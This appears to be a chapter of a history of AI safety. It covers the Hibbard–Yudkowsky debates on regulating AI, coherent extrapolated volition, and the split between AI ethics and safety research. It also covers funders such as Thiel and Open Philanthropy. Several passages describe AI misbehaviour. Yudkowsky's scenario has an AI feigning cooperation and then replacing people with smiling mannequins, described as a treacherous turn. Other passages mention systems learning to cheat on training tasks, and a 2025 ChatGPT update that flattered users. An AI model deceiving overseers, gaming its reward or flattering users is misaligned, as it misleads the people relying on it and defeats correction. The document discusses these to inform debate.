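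In a reply that Hibbard quoted on 11 May, Yudkowsky said this argument depended on a mistaken picture of AI, and he listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making. Three of them were that AI systems are tools that amplify their users' goals, that no project gets far ahead of the others, and that officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. Yudkowsky argued that voting on an AI's goals makes sense only if different choices lead to different results that officials can understand. Otherwise, he wrote, "there's nothing worth voting on." Hibbard denied holding several of these views. He said he had never claimed that safe AI would be easy, and he pointed out that officials already regulated nuclear power plants.

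Goertzel suggested that their real disagreement was about speed, and Hibbard largely agreed. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, partly because even a very clever machine would need experience before it could use its intelligence well. That would give the public time to become frightened and demand action. He conceded that regulation would come too late if the change was too sudden for governments to respond. He wanted no restrictions yet, because he thought regulating the experiments of 2003 would be counterproductive. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how fast the change would come five years after Hibbard and Goertzel did.

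Hibbard's forecast about ownership has held up well. A few companies with enormous computing budgets built the leading AI systems of the 2020s and decide how those systems should behave. Very large numbers of people also talk with these companies' chatbots, and some treat them as friends. But Hibbard assumed that owners could give an AI the values they wanted, which Yudkowsky doubted. A company that wants profit may get a system that has learned to cheat on its training tasks.

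### One specific regulation

Yudkowsky then set a challenge: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He wrote that everyone who favoured regulation had failed the challenge. On 29 May Hibbard tried to meet it, though he admitted that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement.

His rule required any machine that could learn and perform at least N mathematical operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial goal. He guessed that N might be 10¹⁵, 25 times the speed of a computing centre he cited as an example of where machine intelligence would probably first appear. Weather forecasting and other harmless uses could get exemptions. Experts in human behaviour would train a separate program to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would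 try to produce more of whatever that program recognized.

He proposed to enforce the rule mainly through the supply of computer chips, because few factories make them even though chips are everywhere. Manufacturers could design powerful chips to detect when someone had joined them into a large cluster, and to stop working unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Only inspected centres could buy the fastest chips. Police would recruit informers, since an ambitious project needs many experts, who can be bribed or fall out with each other. An international agency like the one for nuclear energy would coordinate inspections.

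In the strictest version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project would be allowed to build powerful learning machines. In a milder version, private companies could also get licences, with inspectors working inside their design teams. Hibbard listed ways either version might fail. Goertzel's own AI project might reach human-level intelligence on a computer far below the threshold, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire some brilliant designers.

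This proposal was a serious answer to the challenge, but its numerical limit became outdated. By 2022 a single data-centre chip could perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so regulators would have had to keep raising the limit. The part about chips also answered one of Yudkowsky's objections from 2001, that a court could not verify whether a mind was Friendly, because an inspector can count chips without knowing anything about the mind they run.

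Hibbard expected governments to build AI for military and political power, yet the strict version of his proposal would give the government a monopoly on it. He relied on an "aggressive public movement" to keep that government honest, but did not explain how the movement would survive if officials turned the AI against it.

### The mannequins

Yudkowsky attacked the happiness rule instead, and the next day Hibbard quoted his objection and tried to answer it. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI with this goal could drug everyone into bliss, or it could make "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. If the recognition program gave one point for each happy face and could not distinguish a person from a good model, ten billion happy people would earn 10¹⁰ points, while one quintillion mannequins would earn 10¹⁸, a hundred million times as many. The AI would make people happy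 only until it was strong enough to replace them, an early example of what Bostrom later called a treacherous turn.

Hibbard replied that only a crude machine would behave like this, and that a truly intelligent one would learn that happiness goes with family, freedom, health and meaningful work. He pointed out that babies start with simple responses to warmth and milk and grow into people who love their mothers. He said he was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to replace her with "a doll and a tape recording".

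The reply confuses knowing what people value with wanting it, much as Yudkowsky had in 1997. Hibbard cares about his wife, so he would not accept a recording, though one would be enough if he wanted only the sound.

Yudkowsky was right about the flaw in Hibbard's type of design, but his argument doesn't show that such designs are "invariably fatal", as he claimed. They would be fatal only if the machine could remake the world and nobody corrected its recognition program in time. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, after training that had given more weight to their approval. This was the kind of fault Yudkowsky described, since the system had learned to win approval instead of being helpful, but people noticed it and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

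Yudkowsky also used the flaw as evidence against democratic control. "There is no divine right of democracy," he wrote, and he thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. Elsewhere, Hibbard compared the institute's contempt for the public to that of the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s.

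Yudkowsky's distrust of legislators was reasonable on the happiness clause. If a careless company chooses a bad goal, a law requiring that goal would make every company that obeys it repeat the mistake. But he had refuted only that clause, and even without it, Hibbard's controls on large computers would have limited who could build a powerful AI and might have delayed its development. A delay would have been valuable because, by his own account, Yudkowsky had concluded a few months earlier that he was not ready to write one safely. Many years later, he supported an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

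### Whose values?

A year after the dispute, Yudkowsky published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a new answer to the question of whose values a superintelligence should serve. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he said but has not helped him. Fred's extrapolated volition is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

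Yudkowsky proposed to do this for the whole of humanity. The AI would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would act where these wishes agreed. A strong and settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent. In his first version of the rules, the AI needed more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would shut itself down.

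He intended this only as a starting point. Once the AI had worked out what people would want, it could replace the procedure with whatever they would prefer, including no superintelligence at all. The programmers would therefore not need to get every moral question right the first time. He thought they deserved no larger vote than anyone else. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he repeated that the programmers should not build in their own favourite ideas, whether libertarianism or socialism. This is good evidence that he did not want to impose extropian politics on the future, even though those politics had influenced his views on regulation.

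He also hoped to remove people's motive for fighting over the first AI. Asked what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote one, he answered that they would probably fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, just as well-meaning but careless researchers might fill it with tiny smiling faces. Either outcome would kill everyone, and the researchers were more likely to cause theirs first. He called political argument about this a tempting distraction.

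He then imagined terrorists skilled enough to avoid that mistake and cautious enough to worry about their own errors. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was programming a superintelligence, so that even he would not ruin the future of Islam. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he would refuse. The best they can do is advise him to look beyond his present beliefs and include everyone in the world. The terrorists can follow this advice themselves if they are confident that wiser people would accept Islam, and the programmer can follow it because he expects wiser people to agree with him.

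The argument is clever, but it works only for people who care more about being right than about being in charge. Yudkowsky acknowledged that some people would just want to own the world, and called his example of such a person Dennis. He asked readers to filter out every project run by a Dennis, then considered whether the remaining projects had anything to fight over. Hibbard asked how anyone would do this filtering.

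In December 2005 Hibbard replied in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. He thought the new theory was an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good". But he found it hard to imagine the institute building AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense or the Japanese government. If it did, he thought, the US government would take over the project and threaten its members with prison. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and was threatened with prison. This precedent supports his case only partly, since Hibbard added that the government later more or less gave up trying to suppress encryption research.

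Hibbard also doubted that humanity's wishes would converge, however well the machine predicted them. If they didn't, the system might shut down safely, as Yudkowsky intended, but others could still build a superintelligence another way. He also asked why Yudkowsky expected his own AI to recognize human screams when he thought Hibbard's could not recognize smiles. The question was fair, because both designs need a machine that correctly identifies people and what they want.

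In May 2006 he sent Yudkowsky another question through the organizers of a Stanford event. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he asked whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce a friendly design without government. The theory of extrapolated volition describes what a winning machine should do but does not say how to enforce that design. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the theory, recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can aim an AI at a complicated target. This postpones the question of whose values to serve until someone has solved the aiming problem.

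### Politics elsewhere in the movement

Other transhumanists treated politics as central. James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, ran the World Transhumanist Association and founded IEET with Bostrom in 2004. In essays on "democratic transhumanism" and in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he rejected both bans on new technology and the extropians' faith in markets. He wanted democratic governments to test technologies for safety and make the benefits available to everyone, so that the rich would not improve themselves and leave the rest behind. Hughes shared the extropians' hopes without their distrust of the state, but he wrote mostly about medicine and human enhancement and did not work out how to govern a company with a superintelligence.

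Bostrom had developed a more abstract way to think about control, the "singleton", though in November 1998 he told the extropians that he was still looking for a good definition of it. He said a singleton could contain many independent minds, as long as the world no longer wasted resources through competition in the way Hanson pictured colonists racing to use up the resources of space. He left open what goals a singleton would pursue.

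*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligence could qualify. Bostrom thought a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He saw a reason to favour a good one, because it could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races. The concept can be used to compare a tyrant's AI with a benevolent one, but it does not help prevent a tyrant from gaining control.

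The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, was much more alarmed by the same idea. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in the book that Bostrom and Ćirković published in 2008, he argued that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century had not lasted for two reasons. Leaders died and their successors often relaxed the system, and people could compare their lives with those in freer countries. Technology that stopped aging, the extropians' greatest hope, could remove the first weakness, since a dictator who didn't age would need no successor. A world government could remove the second by leaving no freer country for comparison.

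Caplan, an economist, guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. His guess depended heavily on the number of independent countries. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if that number did not fall and 25 per cent if it fell to one. Bostrom saw unified control as a possible solution to global dangers, while Caplan feared that those dangers would frighten people into accepting a world government.

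### Discussion without a research programme

By 2012 the Singularity Institute no longer dismissed the political problem. Luke Muehlhauser, by then its director, exchanged letters with Hibbard over three months. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard wrote that he worried less about an AI that failed to understand human values than about one that understood its rich and powerful masters and helped them dominate everyone else. He thought many experts dismissed AI's dangers because they considered only the risk of a machine escaping human control. Muehlhauser called politics a "Very Hard Problem" and was not sure whether it was harder than the technical problem.

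Muehlhauser suggested persuading leading researchers to slow down, or getting governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he warned that this might start an arms race. He doubted the public could make wise decisions about such a complicated subject. Hibbard answered that movements for civil rights, consumer safety and arms control had sometimes succeeded. He proposed building on existing worries about privacy and about machines replacing workers' skills.

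One reader's comment shows how the community's other assumptions made this problem a low priority. The reader imagined an exclusive group that builds an AI for itself but cares slightly about everyone else, and spends 0.001 per cent of its resources on them. The reader calculated that this would be worse than a Friendly AI by a factor of only 100,000, and called that negligible compared with the difference between a Friendly AI and an unfriendly one. If 10³⁸ simulated people could be alive at once, as Bostrom estimated, 0.001 per cent of the resources would still support 10³³. The reader assumed that the group would be slightly generous, and gave no weight to whether anyone else has a say in how they live. Another reader thought that an AI serving the most powerful 1 per cent was much more likely than an accident that destroyed civilization.

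The founders argued for weeks on SL4 about who would control AI, gave names to the possible outcomes and published a chapter on permanent tyranny. But nobody turned this into a sustained research programme comparable to the one on an AI's goals. Such a programme could have studied how a company or government might use AI to seize power, or how inspectors might find a secret project. Hibbard had outlined some of the second topic in a single email. Detailed work on AI-assisted coups came more than a decade after his exchange with Muehlhauser.

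Extropian politics explain the hostility to regulation better than they explain the neglect of how governments might use AI against their citizens. People who distrust governments have an obvious reason to study that risk, and Caplan, a libertarian, did study how tyranny might become permanent. The belief that nobody yet knew how to direct a superintelligence was probably a bigger reason for the neglect, because it made who would own one seem like a question for later.

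## Why were present-day harms left to other researchers?

The founders did argue about who would own a superintelligence, but they wrote much less about the software that banks, courts and employers were already using. Muehlhauser noted in a 2012 history of concern about AI that people who studied the risks of superintelligence had little contact with people who worked on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave morally.

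Machine ethicists usually had machines with limited abilities in mind. For example, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson programmed a small robot to remind patients to take their medicine. When a patient refused, the robot had to weigh the harm of a missed dose against the patient's right to decide, then choose whether to tell a doctor.

Yudkowsky and the machine ethicists had overlooked each other's work. In January 2006 Yudkowsky explained that he had cited no major works on his subject because he knew of none. Muehlhauser listed more than thirty that *Creating Friendly AI* could have cited, the oldest from 1952. Machine ethicists, meanwhile, had mostly ignored problems that the book discussed, such as wireheading and fast takeoff. Muehlhauser and his colleague Louie Helm tried to connect the two fields by asking what a superintelligence would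 do if it followed the moral theories philosophers had proposed. One designed to maximize pleasure, for instance, might wire up everyone's brain to produce it.

Neither group spent much time on discrimination by existing software. Machine ethicists wanted to give robots good principles, but a lending program has no principles and may repeat the patterns in a bank's past decisions. Other computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists took up that problem.

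### The case for ignoring current systems

Members of the early safety community seldom defended this choice at length, but their reasons can be inferred from what they wrote about priorities. They judged dangers by how much they threatened humanity's whole future, and by that measure the harms of existing software were tiny. If 10³⁸ people could one day be alive at once, as Bostrom estimated, a project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10³² lives on average. Lending software could not do comparable damage, because only about eight billion people are alive today.

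If we count only people alive now, the same project saves far fewer lives, 8,000 on average. That is still a lot, but a campaign against a faulty medical program might save as many.

Hope for superintelligence was a further reason to leave unfair software alone, since Yudkowsky expected a successful project to solve humanity's other problems too.

Another reason was that the risks the early safety community chose were neglected. Bostrom had argued in 2002 that a little money would achieve a lot in a subject hardly anyone studied, and the subject remained neglected for over a decade. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a review for donors, reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of only about $1 million a year, even after Elon Musk had given $10 million for research on such risks. Lawyers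 and regulators were already fighting ordinary discrimination. But there was also very little research on discrimination by machine-learning systems before about 2014, so a newcomer looking for a neglected subject could have chosen that instead.

The community also doubted that work on current systems would help with superintelligence. A credit-scoring formula cannot rewrite itself or hide its intentions, so making it fairer would have taught Yudkowsky little about a mind that could do both. This was a good reason in 2000, but it became weaker as companies began building general-purpose models, because one model could now produce both everyday harms and the early signs of more serious ones.

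### Lanier and Carrico

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, thought this fixation on the future was already doing damage. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", which held that people are only patterns of information and that computers would come to control matter and life, perhaps around 2020. His main objection was that people who believed this put up with bad software for the sake of a future that might never come.

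Lanier's best example was that Americans were borrowing money they did not need because they knew the simple programs that rated their credit would reward them for it. He connected this with the Turing test, which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell it from a person. Lanier argued that the machine might pass because it has become cleverer or because the judge has become stupider. People who rearranged their finances to suit a crude program were making it look intelligent.

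Lanier's complaint is an early one about the kind of automated decisions that fairness researchers later studied, though he objected to poor design and did not discuss discrimination. He gave little evidence that faith in AI led banks to adopt credit scores. Banks had an ordinary commercial reason to do so, since the scores make lending decisions quick and cheap.

Some extropians liked the essay. On their mailing list, Dan Fabulich called it "a fantastically good piece of work". Anders Sandberg was less impressed overall, but agreed that people had written a lot of badly thought-out "fluff" about technology transforming the world, and admitted to writing some himself.

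Dale Carrico, who taught at Berkeley, made a more political criticism. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) argued that there are only particular technologies, not technology in general, and that they help some people and harm others. He thought talk of technological progress hid this. When someone promised to enhance human beings, he wanted to know who would benefit, what would be lost and what the risks were.

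One of Carrico's examples shows how a prediction can hurt people before it comes true. Some US senators wanted to raise the retirement age because people were supposedly living much longer, and he complained that they were quoting futurists. He pointed out that working people who reached retirement were not gaining years nearly as fast as promised. They would lose part of their pensions because of an expectation about other people's lifespans. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he wrote that the movement had a "disproportionate and deranging influence" on decisions about technology.

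Carrico also mocked the idea that faster chips would lead to superintelligence, which he thought no more likely than getting it from a growing pile of abacuses. That comparison now looks weak, since more computing power turned out to be one of the main reasons AI improved. But his question about who gains and who loses doesn't depend on the comparison, and it matters more if the technology works.

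### The growth of fairness research

Scholars were studying biased software well before the Singularity Institute existed. In 1996, the year Yudkowsky announced his first essay to the extropians, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems*. One of their cases was an airline reservation system that favored its owners' flights on screen. Travel agents tended to book from the first screen, so rival airlines lost business.

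Machine learning made bias harder to find, because a program could learn to discriminate without anyone writing a discriminatory rule. In 2014 a few researchers started a workshop on fairness and accountability at a leading machine-learning conference. Two years later the news organization ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict which defendants would commit further crimes. In one Florida county, the program had rated 45 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. The program's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

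Both sides could be right. Suppose a program assesses two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in group A will reoffend but only 20 in group B. It flags 50 people in A, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 in B, of whom 16 do. In each group, 80 per cent of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 80 per cent of all reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in A who would not reoffend, which is 20 per cent, and only 4 of the 80 in B, which is 5 per cent. Researchers soon proved that if groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can make all three of these percentages equal across groups. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters most. The problem of telling a machine exactly what people want had therefore arisen in an ordinary court program, without superintelligence.

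The best-known experiment in the field is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so a program could score well while failing on darker-skinned people. They gathered 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They classified each face by sex and by skin type, which they rated on a scale from dermatology, and compared the programs' error rates across these groups.

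| Company | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall error rates did not show most of the problem. Even a comparison by skin type alone would have understated it, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Official portraits are also easier to classify than most everyday photographs, so the programs may have done worse in ordinary use.

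All three companies released new versions, which Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent, and IBM's to 17 per cent. Buolamwini and Gebru had found a measurable fault in products on sale, and the makers could reduce it within about a year. Researchers on superintelligence had nothing comparable to test. But accuracy is only part of what worries people about facial recognition, because a more accurate system would also help a government track its citizens.

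In 2021 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critical review of research on large language models. They argued that a huge collection of text from the internet is not a fair sample of what people think. For example, the developers of one model chose web pages linked from Reddit, where about two-thirds of American users were men. Gebru and her colleagues also warned about the energy that training consumes, and about readers who trust fluent text. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

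The title of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" refers to its claim that a language model strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Later models are much more capable than this description suggests, but the paper's points about data, energy and misplaced trust do not depend on it. Managers at Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the employees' names, and she left in December 2020 after a dispute over this. She said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. Gebru later became a leading critic of the safety community's transhumanist roots.

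### How separate the two fields became

By the 2020s people commonly called these two areas AI ethics and AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the distance between them in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

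Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The figure would have been about 51 per cent if specialists had chosen partners without regard to field, so the preference is strong. But they classed just over half of these people as mixed, because their papers contained keywords of both kinds, and the 83.1 per cent figure appears to leave out collaborations with them. The separate figures for safety (73.5 per cent) and ethics (68.2 per cent) combine to give exactly 83.1 per cent when those collaborations are excluded, so the divide is between specialists.

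Roytburg and Miller also argued that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. They found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety specialist to an ethics specialist. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration exists because a few people write with a great many others, as happens in many sciences. Chains of up to five steps connected only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent with random labels, which is a clearer sign of separation.

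These data start in 2020, long after the fields had formed, so they cannot show what caused the split. They also leave out blogs such as LessWrong, where the early safety community did much of its work. Finally, they track who wrote papers together, not who read one another's work.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, published in March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers study, using the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. They took 1,770 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences, both founded in 2018, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier survey, research groups and individual researchers. One of them then assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies.

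Discrimination was the most common concern in the ethics papers. They were also almost the only papers to cover software that manages workers, unequal environmental damage and people's inability to challenge a machine's decision. Safety papers were almost the only ones to cover systems that improve themselves or secretly cooperate with one another. Ethics researchers often involved the people a system affects in their research, but safety researchers rarely did.

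Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found much common ground between ethics and safety researchers. Both groups want to understand how models reach their answers, but ethics researchers mostly want to hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want to prevent it. Both worry about misleading tests and weak regulation, and both increasingly study malicious use. The wording of their papers has grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. This may reflect shared interests, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warned that AI writing tools could also be making everyone's prose more similar.

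One common arrangement has been described as a bargain in which one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment. Under this arrangement, both groups can neglect problems that involve fairness and alignment together.

### Does talk of extinction distract from current harms?

Dividing the work would do little damage if both fields had enough money and attention, but many critics think that safety research takes them from work on present-day harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors made a similar complaint that year, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that the distraction might happen because thought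 experiments about superintelligence make vivid stories that are easy to talk about, even though the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

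Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter. Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If those headlines were distracting, they should also have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. This is how those ratings differed from the control group's:

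| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, only the first increase in capability was clearly more than chance. The drop in impact, the only result that fits the distraction claim, came very close but did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group of that experiment, including the one that read about extinction, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

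The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about current harms. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, since participants read five items and answered straight away. They also cannot settle the argument about money or legislators' time, because people can rate two dangers highly at once, while foundations have limited funds and legislative committees have limited days for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes a similar distinction when it contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

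Testing the claim that work on extinction risk diverted money from work on present-day harms would require knowing what funders and officials would have done otherwise. The claim is weak for the years before 2014. Two institutes with about $1 million a year each could not have deprived another field of funds, and their donors cared about superintelligence, so those donors would probably not have funded studies of court software instead. Diversion became more plausible once large foundations, companies and governments took an interest in extinction risk.

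### What should count as AI safety?

The field's name can also influence where money goes. If "AI safety" means preventing extinction, a government that asks for safety experts will not invite specialists in discrimination. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), proposes a broader definition: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size and timing of the harm make no difference.

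They compared this with two narrower definitions of the field, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering. They asked which definition best explained what safety researchers have in common, and which would do most to reduce harm. They pointed out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, so a definition based on future catastrophes fits it badly. An engineering definition would exclude Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence, because he used no engineering methods.

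Their strongest example is that a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training text contained both. Someone who learns to remove one may learn to remove the other. This undermines the old argument that work on current systems has little bearing on more dangerous ones, at least where the causes are the same. But it does not show that a method for removing hate speech would also work on a system that was trying to deceive its makers.

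Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worried about gatekeeping. Two teams might run nearly the same experiment, but only the team that described its results as a step towards controlling future systems would count as doing safety research. And a company could boast of its work on distant catastrophes while resisting rules about its current products. They recommended that researchers studying all kinds of harm publish in the same places, and that AI companies stop keeping separate ethics and safety teams.

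Their definition still excludes much of the work on justice for people whom AI has already injured. It also excludes research on who has a right to exercise power through AI, unless that research aims to reduce harm.

Someone who fears extinction could reply that a field needs priorities, because if every harm counts, the few people working on the worst ones may lose money and attention to more familiar problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipated this worry and answered that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. They said it would still come first if it reduced harm more than other work, though they suspected it would not.

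Their answer is fair, but it assumes that people can agree on how to compare harms. Funders who count possible future people will rank extinction far higher than those who count only the living. Even the latter would have to compare an uncertain number of deaths with a known number of unfair refusals or lost jobs. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) accept a broad idea of safety and argue that the greatest immediate risk may be to workers, citing a 21 per cent fall in freelance writing and coding posts after ChatGPT appeared. Under a shared definition of safety, the same reviewers would consider both their proposal and a plan to control superintelligence, but they would still need a way to choose between them.

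## How did the early priorities reach funders and laboratories?

For most of the field's history, a handful of wealthy donors chose what to fund. One of the first, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, gave the Singularity Institute $100,000 in 2006. The next year he backed a $400,000 matching challenge for research on "safe, stable self-improving systems". Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) relayed the announcement, which came with a video of interviews with people including Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned for research to end ageing.

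Thiel seems to have regarded the institute as one of several bold projects. In December 2010 he invited wealthy people from Silicon Valley to an evening of "Breakthrough Philanthropy". According to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*, he offered to match each guest's gifts to eight organizations, up to $1,000 each. With about 200 guests, this could have cost him $1.6 million. Besides the Singularity Institute, the eight included Foresight, an anti-ageing foundation, a group that wanted to build self-governing cities at sea, and Humanity Plus, as the World Transhumanist Association now called itself. Most of these aims would have been familiar to an extropian in 1996. Because Thiel funded techno-optimist projects along with the institute's warning about AI, his gifts are poor evidence that he ranked misalignment above other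 dangers.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was more clearly persuaded by the warning. GiveWell describes him as a major donor to the institute who later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, he asked for research on "tripwires", hidden shutdown mechanisms like those Bostrom later considered in *Superintelligence*. In 2021 Tallinn led the first large investment in the AI company Anthropic, worth $124 million.

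Elon Musk's money went to a wider group of researchers. He had recommended Bostrom's book to his Twitter followers in 2014, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which had just brought AI researchers together at a conference in Puerto Rico. The institute held an open competition for grants and chose 37 projects that July, many of them at universities.

The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016. In 2017 it promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

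Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has made more than $205 million in grants for "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, staff member Asya reports that one of its teams gave away over $150 million in 2025. That team tries to get more people working to prevent global catastrophes, mainly those involving AI. The two totals may cover different budgets, so they can't safely be added. But even $150 million is about 75 times the combined annual budget of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute around 2015.

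### The Singularity Summits and DeepMind

Many of these donors and researchers met at the Singularity Summits, conferences that the Singularity Institute ran from 2006 to 2012. The first was held at Stanford, and Hibbard had asked its organizers to pass on his question. Tallinn told GiveWell that the Summits were valuable for discussing and spreading the institute's ideas.

The speakers did not all share those ideas. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Karnofsky wrote that he had listened to the institute's two most famous supporters, Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, and concluded that neither agreed with the institute. Thiel appeared to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that openness and strong institutions would keep AI safe. Karnofsky suspected that they supported the institute because they liked the Summits or ambitious technology.

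The speakers at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco included Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky online two years earlier, and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former computer game designer. They were starting DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to build general-purpose AI, and they needed an investor who would pay for years of research without a product. The journalist Hagey (2025) traces DeepMind's connection with Thiel to Yudkowsky. Thiel's firm invested about £1.4 million, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

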